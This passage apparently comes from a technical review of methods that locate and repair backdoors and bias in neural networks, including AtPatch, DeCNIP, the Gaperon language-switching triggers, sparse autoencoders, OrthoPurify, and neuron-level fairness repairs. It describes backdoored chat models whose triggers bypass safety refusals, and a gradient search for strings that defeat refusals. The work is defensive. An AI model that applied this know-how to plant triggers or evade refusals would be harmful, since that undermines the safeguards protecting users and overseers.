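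1. Gather clean inputs and inputs that show the fault. For a backdoor, this means reconstructing a trigger in the same way as Neural Cleanse. For unfairness, it means changing the protected attribute and keeping the cases where the prediction changes.
2. Train a small detector network on the attention maps, averaged over heads, to recognise the columns that belong to the trigger or attribute.
3. On each new input, replace any column the detector flags with the average column from clean inputs, and rescale the others so that each row still adds up to 1.

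If column k is flagged and its clean average in row i is b, the weight of every other token j becomes

A_ij · (1 − b)/(1 − A_ik).

Suppose the trigger has a weight of 0.71, its clean average is 0.05, and another token has a weight of 0.10. The trigger's weight falls to 0.05 and the other token's rises to 0.10 × 0.95/0.29, or 0.33.

Weng and colleagues tested nine backdoored image transformers and seven combinations of tabular dataset and protected attribute. The table gives averages. In it, "unfairness" means individual unfairness, and ADF is a method that retrains the model on examples of discrimination.

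| Method | Attack success | Accuracy | Unfairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 98.83% | 88.92% | 9.93% | 79.20% |
| Fine-Pruning | 8.28% | 75.41% | – | – |
| CARE | 7.62% | 68.58% | 2.03% | 77.36% |
| IDNN | 9.50% | 73.14% | 2.71% | 77.71% |
| ADF | – | – | 2.83% | 73.87% |
| AtPatch | 0.46% | 88.85% | 0.04% | 79.17% |

CARE, IDNN and Fine-Pruning removed most of the backdoor behaviour but badly damaged the models. In one CIFAR-10 transformer, CARE lowered accuracy from 81.81% to 27.15%. Weng and colleagues attribute the damage to attention, which makes the same neuron behave differently on different inputs, so a permanent edit that helps on triggered inputs can do harm on clean ones.

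Part of AtPatch's advantage probably comes from intervening only when its detector flags an input. A method that switched off neurons only on flagged inputs might also preserve accuracy. Comparing AtPatch with such a method would show how much it matters to intervene on attention rather than neurons.

The detector is necessary. Without it, replacing one to three random columns left a faint, semi-transparent trigger working 89.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the full method. Rescaling matters too, since leaving it out raised the success rate of a *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.6% to 22.37%. In six of the harder cases, the detector missed less than 1% of faulty attention maps and wrongly flagged 2% to 10% of clean ones.

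AtPatch was also the fastest to prepare. Gathering the inputs took about 13 seconds, collecting attention maps under 30 seconds, and training the detector about a minute. IDNN took 21 minutes on average to analyse the neurons' contributions, and more than three hours on T2T-ViT, the transformer used for CIFAR-10. CARE took over an hour, and Fine-Pruning took 2 minutes to prune and 43 to retrain. However, AtPatch slows every prediction, adding 0.1 milliseconds to the usual 0.5 if the detector finds nothing and 0.8 if it flags a column.

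The defender must have a good reconstruction of the trigger, or know which attribute to protect, to label the faulty columns. AtPatch therefore shares the weaknesses of trigger inversion. It also needs a trigger that occupies particular tokens. A slight warping of the whole image affects every token, so no column would stand out. The experiments did not include such an attack.

The fairness results are less impressive than they look. In a table of personal data, the protected attribute is a single known field, and setting it to the same value for everybody would reduce this measure of unfairness to zero without a detector. AtPatch does something similar by limiting the attention that the field receives. A reduction in the gap between groups would have been stronger evidence, because other fields can stand in for race or gender.

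These models are also much smaller than current language models. Weng and colleagues ran only one test on text, in which BERT, an older language model, classified film reviews. AtPatch reduced the attack success rate from 97.90% to 0.70%. Applying AtPatch to a model that writes long answers would mean checking the attention maps in every layer each time the model produces a token.

### Attention heads and MLP blocks

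Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether attention or the MLP blocks matter more. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers give certain attention heads unusually consistent patterns across several language models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested causes more directly by making one head at a time in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens. Doing this to a single head in the most important layers reduced the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%.

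An earlier experiment found the reverse. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) replaced the outputs of whole modules with their averages in a toy model of 338,000 parameters. The backdoor failed without certain MLP activations. It also needed the attention heads, but these could be left as they were in the clean model. Attention may therefore carry the trigger's information without containing any of the attacker's changes.

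### DeCNIP: damping neurons that respond to the trigger

DeCNIP, introduced by Li, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, looks for the backdoor in the MLP blocks. It is designed for chat models that refuse harmful requests unless the request contains a trigger. The researchers noticed that the trigger made the model's activations on harmful requests more like those on harmless ones. This suggested that a defender could search for a trigger by looking for text that makes the model treat harmful requests as harmless.

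The search starts with three exclamation marks as the candidate trigger. It then looks for a trigger that minimises the difference, measured by cross-entropy, between the model's outputs on harmful requests with the trigger added and its outputs on harmless requests. Text can't change gradually as pixel colours can, so at each step the method uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, tests a batch of candidates that each replace one token, and keeps the best. It saves any candidate that makes the model answer enough of the harmful requests.

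DeCNIP then compares two mean activations for each neuron. A_trig is the mean over harmful requests with a trigger. A_normal is the average of the means over harmless requests and over harmful requests without a trigger. The method selects a neuron if it meets either of these rules:

- **Over-activation:** A_trig and A_normal are both positive, A_trig − A_normal > η, and (A_trig − A_normal)/A_normal > λ.
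- **Sign change:** A_trig and A_normal have opposite signs, and |A_trig − A_normal| > η.

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron that rises from 2.0 to 3.5 qualifies because it gains 1.5, or 75%. A rise from 8.0 to 9.5 is the same size but doesn't qualify, because it is only 19%. A neuron that goes from −0.6 to 0.7 qualifies under the sign-change rule.

Li and colleagues apply these rules to the outputs of all three weight matrices in a gated MLP block, so their "neurons" include coordinates of the block's output as well as hidden units. For the gate matrix, they use only the over-activation rule. They then multiply the selected neurons' weights by a small damping factor α instead of setting them to zero.

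The main tests used four attacks on five models with seven to nine billion parameters. Two of the attacks edited the weights directly. The table gives the average success rate of the attackers' original triggers on 712 harmful requests. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of safe answers. The pruning method was designed to compress models.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Pruning | DeCNIP |
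|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.36% | 54.06% | 20.93% | 10.45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.08% | 52.67% | 37.02% | 0.18% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 30.01% | 2.05% | 25.56% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.92% | 1.22% | 32.50% | 1.46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 3.06% | 33.27% | 0.24% |
| Mean | 65.18% | 22.61% | 29.86% | 2.52% |

DeCNIP reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms while damping about 0.1% of the neurons. The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and instruction following. In a sixth model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, the average attack success rate fell from 56.53% to 7.33%, a relative reduction of 87%. Safety fine-tuning did about as well on the Gemma and Qwen models, so DeCNIP's clearest advantage was on the Llama models.

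Damping the outputs of only two of the three matrices usually left more of the backdoor working than damping all three. The damping factor, α, matters more. When α was close to zero, the models lost much of their general ability, and when it was above 0.1, the backdoors began to return. Li and colleagues recommend 0.1, although they list 0.01 in their settings.

Selecting the neurons requires only average activations, which take a few hundred forward passes to compute. The trigger search takes far more. If it used typical settings for such searches, with 256 suggestions for each of the three tokens and a batch of 512 candidates, each step would test 1,280 candidates in total. Testing each one on 50 harmful requests would take 64,000 forward passes, or about four minutes at 4 milliseconds each, so 100 steps would take about seven hours. As with Neural Cleanse, reconstructing the trigger would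 account for most of the computation.

### Whether an activation difference shows a cause

A difference in mean activation shows that a neuron responds to the trigger. DeCNIP's repairs add causal evidence, because damping the selected neurons stopped the backdoors from working. But the repairs don't show that these neurons are specific to the backdoor.

The damping results suggest that many of the selected neurons also serve ordinary tasks. Damping a tenth of a percent of the neurons almost to zero severely damaged ordinary performance, which would not have changed if those neurons served only the backdoor. DeCNIP works by weakening the selected neurons just enough to disable the backdoor.

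The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of adding any strange text. Most of the triggers the search found were fragments such as "migrRep(@\" that didn't resemble the attackers' phrases. Neurons that react to any garbled text at the start of a prompt would therefore pass the selection rules too. Comparing the trigger with equally garbled text that doesn't work as a trigger would rule out those neurons. Damping the same number of randomly chosen neurons would be a useful second control.

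The search may also find a string that gets around the model's refusals but is unrelated to the backdoor, since similar searches find such strings for models without backdoors. The attackers' original triggers also stopped working when the neurons were damped. This is the best evidence that the reconstructed triggers are connected to the backdoor, assuming that they were used to choose the neurons in those tests. Even so, the damping might have made the model more likely to refuse harmful requests in general.

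The selection rules would also miss neurons that the trigger suppresses without changing their sign. If a neuron helps the model refuse harmful requests, its activation might fall from 3.0 to 0.5 when the trigger appears, and neither rule would select it. Damping that neuron wouldn't help repair the model, but someone trying to explain the backdoor would need to know about it.

In the experiments, DeCNIP used information that a defender wouldn't have. The search accepted a trigger only if it worked at least 90% as often as the attacker's original one, and a defender who doesn't know the original can't calculate this threshold. Li and colleagues also adjusted η and λ for each model to keep the number of damped neurons reasonable.

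### How a language-switching trigger works

The Gaperon models offer a better way to study how a backdoor works, because researchers know the triggers and can easily measure the behaviour. They are English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and their developers planted harmless triggers in them during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German.

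In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether these triggers use separate parts of the model or the parts that normally control its language. They compared real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length and patched one attention head at a time to see which heads made French or German more likely. They then repeated the experiment without triggers, comparing English text with text in the target language.

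Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both experiments (Jaccard indices of 0.18 to 0.43), whereas random sets would have an expected index below 0.01. The triggers therefore seem to work through some of the heads that the models also need for ordinary language switching. Disabling shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, both with and without the trigger, so removing these heads could damage normal abilities. For French, the effect was not significant in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest this is because the models saw so much French in training.

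Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They measured the average difference D between the scores of common French tokens and common English ones. They replaced the trigger with noise, restored one component's activation from the triggered run, and calculated

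recovery = 100% × (D_patched − D_corrupted)/(D_triggered − D_corrupted).

If D is 5.5 with the trigger, −2.5 with noise and 2.5 after restoring a component, that component recovers 5.0/8.0, or 62.5%, of the effect.

They found that the trigger works in three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position in the prompt. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%.
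2. The signal passes through the middle layers at that position. In many of these layers, probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the activations as English, even though the model was about to write French.
3. The MLP block in the final layer turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. It accounted for about 62% of the effect.

A defender who looked for French-like activity in the middle layers would have missed this backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues suggest the signal lies at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, but they couldn't confirm this geometrically because the model had no stable French direction in the layers where the signal was best hidden. Their patching experiments are stronger evidence, since they show the signal was necessary in every layer.

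The share attributed to each component also depends on the type of noise. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's embeddings with random numbers, the model produced broken text in six of ten examples, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words. The final MLP's share changed by only about 3 percentage points, but restoring the last position's activation at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect with common words, compared with 1% with random numbers. A ranking of early components could therefore change considerably with the type of noise.

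Replacing the last position's activation at any layer stopped the trigger from working, but could also make the output nonsensical, because that position carries everything else the model needs to predict the next token. The final MLP block contributes most to the backdoor, but it is similarly a poor target because it also produces ordinary French.

These results seem to conflict with *Backdoor Collapse*, where single heads had a large effect, but the measures differ. A head that accounts for a small share of a score difference may still have a large effect on the attack success rate, because a small change in token scores can make many attacks fail. Backdoors added after pretraining may also be more concentrated, although nobody has yet compared the two kinds in the same model.

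### Sparse autoencoder features

The signal at the last position might be separable from the model's other activity with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few features:

x ≈ b + Σ_j h_j·d_j,

where h_j is the strength of feature j, d_j is its direction, and b is a constant vector. Most of the h_j are zero for any given token. A feature's direction can involve every coordinate of x, so a feature may correspond to a pattern that no single neuron represents.

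In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggers found. To test whether the features caused the triggered behavior, they set them to zero on triggered prompts and, separately, added a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger.

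Features that detected the trigger often didn't control the French output. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream (the running total to which each block adds its output) all reached F1 scores of about 1. But setting one autoencoder's attention features to zero didn't reduce the French output, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Setting the best residual-stream features to zero reduced French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time.

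For the German trigger, removing the best residual-stream features reduced German output from 92% to zero, but adding one to clean prompts never produced German. A feature can therefore be necessary for a backdoor without being enough to activate it. Antoun and colleagues think adding the feature failed because German made up less than 1% of the training text.

About 1% of the training examples for the most successful autoencoders contained the triggers, an advantage a defender wouldn't have. When Antoun and colleagues removed all triggers from the training data, they still found residual-stream features in layer 15 that made clean prompts continue in French 91% of the time and in German 93% of the time. But passing activations through these autoencoders alone cut the triggers' success to 16% for French and zero for German, so the researchers couldn't test whether removing the features would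 stop the backdoor. They could test this in layer 26, where removing features reduced French output from 75% to 39% and German output from 92% to 39%.

Choosing features also required triggered prompts, even when the autoencoder was trained without them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could look for features that change the model's language, but would have no direct way to tell which of those features a backdoor uses.

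Training the autoencoders is another obstacle. The main ones were trained on 4 billion tokens of text. Running an 8-billion-parameter model over that much text takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly as many as ablating every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts, although several autoencoders can share the same run. On the 24-billion-parameter model, training did not converge reliably across several layers and settings, and the cost prevented further attempts, so it is unclear whether the method would work on larger models.

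### Directions in vision-language models

Work on vision-language models also suggests that a backdoor can occupy a few directions instead of a few neurons. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In its main setting, the attacker can change only the adapter, a small module that connects the image network to the language model.

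Their method, OrthoPurify, starts with the difference ΔW between the suspicious adapter's weights and the original public ones. It finds the strongest directions in this difference and compares them with those from a few steps of fine-tuning on clean data. In LLaVA, four of the five strongest directions were within 30° of the clean ones, while one was more than 70° away. The method treats directions more than 50° away as belonging to the backdoor and removes them:

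W_repaired = W_backdoored − ΔW·D·Dᵀ,

where the columns of D are the suspicious directions. Removing them reduced the attack success rate in LLaVA to zero. Keeping only those directions restored little of the attack, so the backdoor also depended on changes that it shared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues adapted Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Channel Lipschitz Pruning to these models. Each repair left at least 93% of the weight change along the suspicious directions, measured by squared size, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. This measure favours OrthoPurify, which removes exactly these directions, so the attack success rates are a fairer comparison. OrthoPurify also needs the original weights, which may not exist for a model with a backdoor planted during pretraining.

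Little research appears to trace backdoors to individual neurons in CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. *Neural Antidote* (2025), for example, defends CLIP by tuning the text prompts for each class, which doesn't require finding the responsible neurons.

### Whether the neuron is the right unit

A backdoor signal spread over many coordinates can be nearly impossible to remove one coordinate at a time, even when it is easy to remove its whole direction at once. Suppose the signal lies along a unit vector v spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates of a residual stream. Zeroing ten coordinates removes only 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of the signal's squared size. Replacing the activation vector x with x − (x·v)v removes all of the signal and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged.

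Neurons are probably a poor unit for explaining the Gaperon triggers, which pass through many attention heads and a residual-stream signal before reaching an MLP block that the model needs for ordinary French. Neurons could still be a reasonable unit if a few of them produced or used that signal. DeCNIP's results show that changing a few neurons can disable a backdoor.

Ablating all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about seven minutes, compared with 51 hours for its MLP neurons. Testing the heads first is therefore sensible, but it would not have identified a small set of responsible heads in Gaperon, where the top ten heads in the early layers accounted for at most a quarter of the effect.

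To compare these units fairly, researchers would need to test each method on all three kinds of language model: those with backdoors confined to known neurons, to known heads and to known directions.

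## Neurons behind biased outputs

A search for the neurons behind a bias has no trigger to start from, so it usually starts from matched inputs, which are identical except for a protected attribute. If the output or a neuron's activation differs within a pair, the attribute must be the reason. In a table of personal data, making a pair only requires changing one field, but images are harder. *NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) alters a face photograph until a separate classifier's gender prediction changes. The altered photograph may only be an adversarial example, so the pair may not differ in gender. People can't always check this by eye. For example, Openja and colleagues note that a network can predict gender from retina images, but people can't.

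Bias also has a direction, which makes it harder to rank neurons. Suppose a language model scores "she" 2 points above "he" after "The nurse said that". One neuron adds 3 points to this lead, another subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 2. Removing the first neuron puts "he" 1 point ahead, and removing the second raises the lead of "she" to 5. A score that measures only the size of a neuron's effect would rank the two equally, and a repair that zeroed both would leave the lead at 2.

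### FairNeuron and NeuronFair

Two methods presented at the same software engineering conference in 2022 applied this kind of search to classifiers. NeuronFair scores neuron k by its average change over N matched pairs:

score(k) = (1/N) Σ | f_k(x_i) − f_k(x_i′) |,

where x_i and x_i′ are the two inputs in a pair and f_k is the neuron's activation. It squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 1, picks the layer that reacts most overall, and sets a cut-off where the share of neurons above it equals the cut-off itself. In a 64-neuron layer of a census-income network, the cut-off was 0.33 and 21 neurons exceeded it.

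NeuronFair then uses these neurons to generate more inputs on which the network discriminates. On tabular data, it found about 5.8 times as many such inputs as earlier methods. Zheng and colleagues also report that zeroing the neurons that reacted strongly in many pairs reduced discrimination. The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of each change. Losing the direction matters little for generating test cases but a lot for repair.

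In *FairNeuron*, Gao, Zhai and colleagues (2022) look for neurons that training for accuracy and training for fairness pull in opposite directions. Such neurons tend to be connected, so the method traces paths through the network. It then finds the training examples that activate these paths and retrains the network on them with the neurons outside the paths switched off. This is meant to make the neurons on the paths use all of an example's features instead of relying on the protected attribute. Gao and colleagues report that, on three datasets, the method shrank the gap between groups by 58% on average and took about a fifth of the training time of an earlier method.

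### RUNNER

A 2024 method by Li, Cao and colleagues, in *RUNNER*, replaces the path tracing with a single gradient calculation. Let Gap be the absolute difference between the network's average outputs for two groups. The importance of neuron m, with weights w_m, is the squared change in the gap when the neuron is removed, which the method estimates from the gradient:

importance(m) = (Gap − Gap without m)² ≈ (w_m · ∂Gap/∂w_m)².

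Squaring removes the sign. A neuron whose removal would narrow the gap by 0.1 and one whose removal would widen it by 0.1 both score 0.01. (The paper's pseudo-code leaves out the squaring, and that version would put only the first of them near the top.)

The method selects the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ_m | average activation of m in group 0 − average activation of m in group 1 |.

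The method selects the neurons again after each update, since retraining may create new unfair ones. The missing sign does less harm here than in pruning. If every neuron feeding a linear output had the same average activation in both groups, the average outputs would also be equal, regardless of the direction of each neuron's effect. But when the method equalises the activations of only some neurons, it could still weaken one that had been offsetting the others.

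Li and colleagues compared the method with several others on four tabular datasets. The table gives the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points, followed by accuracy. Reweighing gives some training examples more influence than others. The adversarial method trains a second network to predict the protected attribute, and penalises the classifier when the second network succeeds.

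| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighing | Adversarial | FairNeuron | RUNNER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 17.0 / 85.0% | 10.2 / 81.1% | 6.6 / 82.3% | 17.1 / 85.7% | 4.8 / 83.8% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 17.4 / 65.5% | 2.9 / 64.3% | 12.5 / 65.3% | 19.0 / 65.8% | 0.6 / 64.9% |
| Credit | 13.4 / 68.2% | 13.9 / 60.8% | 12.4 / 68.7% | 15.6 / 71.1% | 5.6 / 65.4% |
| Bar exam (LSAC) | 0.7 / 83.9% | 0.8 / 75.8% | 2.3 / 83.6% | 0.5 / 85.5% | 0.4 / 84.0% |
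| Average time | 16 s | 18 s | 41 s | 342–358 s | 30 s |

FairNeuron's time is a range because the paper gives two figures for the census data. Nearly all of that time went to finding the neurons, which took 692 seconds on the census data, compared with 37 seconds for retraining. RUNNER took about twice as long as ordinary training.

FairNeuron did far worse here than in its developers' own tests. Li and colleagues used a second measure, equalised odds, which adds the gap between groups in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates. Across both measures and four datasets, FairNeuron left the network less fair than ordinary training did in seven of eight cases, though it was always the most accurate method. It has two settings that need tuning, which may explain part of the difference from its developers' results.

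RUNNER had the lowest unfairness in every case, tying with another method in one, but it sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. On the bar exam data, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 67.1%, while the equalised-odds gap fell from 0.024 to 0.018, a change well within the variation between runs.

It is less clear that choosing the right neurons produced these gains, because Li and colleagues did not report applying the same penalty to randomly chosen neurons. On the census data, the gap in positive predictions was smallest (2.3 points) when the method selected half of all neurons and largest (5.3 points) when it selected 5%. The second-highest fifth of neurons in that network reacted to gender almost as strongly as the highest fifth. Both results suggest that the bias was spread across many neurons. In a network that classified celebrity faces as "attractive" or not, the reaction to gender was concentrated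 in the top fifth, and selecting 5% worked slightly better than selecting half.

Simpler methods sometimes worked almost as well. In the same face network, RUNNER reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.496 to 0.050, while oversampling under-represented groups reduced it to 0.056 without searching for neurons. But oversampling did not reduce the gap in positive predictions, which RUNNER cut from 45 points to 21.5.

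### Causal mediation of gender bias

Language models offer many more possible outputs than a yes-or-no classifier, so researchers usually compare the probabilities of two words. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured bias in several sizes of GPT-2 by the ratio

y = P(anti-stereotypical word)/P(stereotypical word).

After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio of the first to the second, y, was about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised y to 13.1. The total effect of this change is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

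To find out how much of the effect passes through a given neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". The neuron's indirect effect is

y(nurse, with the neuron's value from "man")/y(nurse) − 1.

If this raised y from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.5. The measure keeps the sign because a negative effect would mean that the neuron made the stereotyped word more likely. "Neuron" is used more loosely here to mean a coordinate of the model's internal vector for the profession word.

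Vig and colleagues ran this on 2,873 sentences combining 169 professions with 17 templates. In GPT-2 Small, changing the top 4% of neurons together had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Changing more neurons added little, and many of them reduced the effect.

The neurons' individual effects predicted their joint effect poorly. In GPT-2 Small, the individual effects added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons reinforce each other. Part of the difference may come from measuring a ratio, because independent effects on a ratio multiply. If ten neurons each raised y by 50%, together they would multiply it by almost 58, an effect of about 57, although their individual effects would add up to only 5. Vig and colleagues report that their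 results held for other measures, so this may not be the whole explanation.

Copying in a neuron's value from "man" gives the model information that the person is a man, which should make "he" more likely. The top neurons therefore carry information about gender, but they are not necessarily the ones that make the model associate nurses with women.

### Integrated gap gradients

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, adapted integrated gradients, which averages a gradient along a path, to the gap between two groups. Their prompts are sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is [MASK]", where the model fills in the blank. For a neuron whose normal activation is w̄, the integrated gap gradient is

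IG² = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂|P(d₁) − P(d₂)|/∂w (αw̄) dα,

where d₁ and d₂ are the words for the two groups, w is the neuron's activation, and α raises it from zero to its normal value. In practice the method averages the gradient over 20 steps.

Suppose a model gives "female" a probability of 0.30 and "male" 0.10, and zeroing one neuron changes these to 0.22 and 0.14, so the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.08. If only that neuron's activation changes along the integration path, its IG² is 0.12, because integrating the gap's slope gives the total change in the gap. Unless many neurons share a path, the formula as written therefore gives the same score as single ablation but takes more computation.

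Liu and colleagues applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, and to FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa retrained on text with fewer stereotypes. They zeroed every neuron whose score was at least a fifth of the highest. In BERT, only about one neuron met this threshold for gender and 15 for ethnicity, on average. In one gender test on FairBERTa, zeroing the selected neurons narrowed the gap by 23% and doubling their activations widened it by 29%, while changing random neurons had little effect.

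On StereoSet, a separate benchmark, RoBERTa scored the stereotyped sentence higher than the anti-stereotyped one 62.5% of the time before the repair and 57.4% after it, where 50% is ideal. It scored meaningful sentences higher than nonsensical ones 91.7% of the time before the repair and 91.4% after it. When Liu and colleagues instead zeroed all neurons that contributed to either group's probability, the stereotype figure fell to 53.8%, but the model scored meaningful sentences higher only 30.6% of the time, so the drop in bias came mainly from breaking the model.

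They also found about ten bias neurons per case in both RoBERTa and FairBERTa, but in FairBERTa many had moved from the last layers to the first. They suggest that this shift explains why retraining reduced the bias. The count would have stayed the same even if retraining had halved every neuron's contribution, because the cut-off depends on the highest score.

### What each score says about direction

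The absolute value in IG² creates a different problem from the one in NeuronFair. IG² shows whether a neuron widens or narrows the gap, but not which group it favours. Suppose that activating a neuron moves P(d₁) − P(d₂) from 0.10 to −0.10. The absolute gap is 0.10 before and after, so the neuron scores zero even though it reversed the direction of the bias.

| Method | Quantity scored | Shows whether the neuron widens the gap | Shows which group it favours |
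|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronFair | size of the activation change | no | no |
| RUNNER | squared change in the gap | no | no |
| Causal mediation | change in a ratio of probabilities | yes | yes |
| IG² (2024) | change in the absolute gap | yes | no |
| IG² (2026 multilingual study) | change in the signed gap | yes | yes |

### Fairness Pruning

*Fairness Pruning* (2026) shows what can happen when a repair relies on an unsigned score. Its pairs are unfinished prompts such as "A [man/woman] approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed". There are 70 pairs in English and 100 in Spanish, covering age, gender, physical appearance, race and ethnicity, and religion. For each neuron, the method averages the activation over all tokens in each prompt and computes

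BiasScore = average over pairs of | mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2 |.

If a neuron averages 0.8 and 0.5 on one pair and 0.2 and 0.6 on another, its score is the average absolute difference, (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35. Keeping the signs would give −0.05, because the neuron responded in opposite directions on the two pairs. A signed score would show which attribute excites the neuron more, but it still wouldn't show how the neuron affects the output.

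The researchers tested two Llama-3.2 models, with one and three billion parameters, and Salamandra-2B, which had more Spanish in its training data. In all three, the last layer had the highest average score in every category and both languages. The score doesn't adjust for the usual size of a neuron's activations, so layers with larger activations would rank higher even if they were no more sensitive relative to that size.

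They then zeroed between 1 and 40 neurons and measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups. The text settles the answer in some questions but not in the ambiguous ones, where the right choice is "unknown". A positive score means the model's errors lean towards stereotypes. The table shows the scores for religion in English.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Unambiguous questions |
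|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Zeroing five neurons in the smaller model reduced bias on ambiguous questions but increased it on the others. Zeroing 40 increased bias on both kinds of question. In Salamandra, zeroing five religion neurons changed one Spanish score from about −7% to −11.6%, while zeroing 40 changed it to −0.5%.

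Zeroing one neuron had almost no effect, even though its religion score was 32% higher than the next-highest neuron's. Across all BBQ categories, the two bias scores changed by 0.12 and 0.07 points, and the model continued five of nine test prompts exactly as before.

Most of these changes involve very few answers. English BBQ has 1,200 religion questions, half of them ambiguous, so switching one answer from the stereotyped person to the other moves the ambiguous score by a third of a percentage point. The drop from 5.33% to 3.67% is equivalent to five such switches, and the largest drop, from 6.00% to 1.50%, to about 14. The experiments did not include randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to tell how many answers would have changed if other neurons had been chosen.

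The smaller model kept an average of 99.5% of its performance on general benchmarks, and the researchers conclude that bias and general ability depend on circuits separate enough to edit independently. But they did not measure general ability for the two largest interventions on religion in the table (40 neurons in the smaller model and 20 in the larger). Where they did measure it, bias had also changed little, so the edits may have been too small to have much effect on either.

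### Bias neurons in four languages

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used IG² but kept the sign of the gap, P(d₁) − P(d₂), where d₁ is always the more stereotyped answer. One prompt asks the model to fill the blank in "[___] are always too sensitive about things", with "Women" as d₁ and "Men" as d₂. The researchers added up each neuron's scores over 4,289 prompts in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, then suppressed the 500 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.1% of those in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

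The comparison method uses only activations. It records how often a neuron is active on sentences with each type of bias and on neutral sentences from Wikipedia, rescales these rates to add up to 1, and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p. A neuron that is active mostly on age-biased sentences has low entropy and counts as an age-bias neuron. Wikipedia differs from the biased sentences in style as well as content, so some of these neurons may respond to style rather than bias.

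The table shows bias on ambiguous BBQ questions, scored from −1 to 1, and the accuracy lost on general knowledge benchmarks after suppressing the IG² neurons.

| Model | Bias before | After suppressing entropy neurons | After suppressing IG² neurons | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 10.29 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 4.41 points |
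| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.51 points |

IG² reduced bias more than the entropy method did in all three models, although the entropy method selected more neurons, between about 750 and 1,700 for each type of bias. The IG² repair reduced bias in every language, but the size of the reduction varied. In Gemma, the largest reduction was in German, at 36%. In Olmo, it was in Filipino, at 56%, and bias in German fell by only 5%. In Llama, the entropy method increased bias in German from 0.21 to 0.30.

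Llama's large improvement needs some caution. The bias score is

(1 − accuracy) · (2 × share of stereotyped answers among those other than "unknown" − 1).

A model that picked one of the three options at random would score zero, as would one that always answered "unknown". After the repair, Llama scored 0.00 in Filipino, but it had also lost about a fifth of its accuracy on general benchmarks across the four languages. Some of the improvement could therefore come from damage to the model's general ability. Testing the repaired model on BBQ questions whose answer is in the text would help show whether it does.

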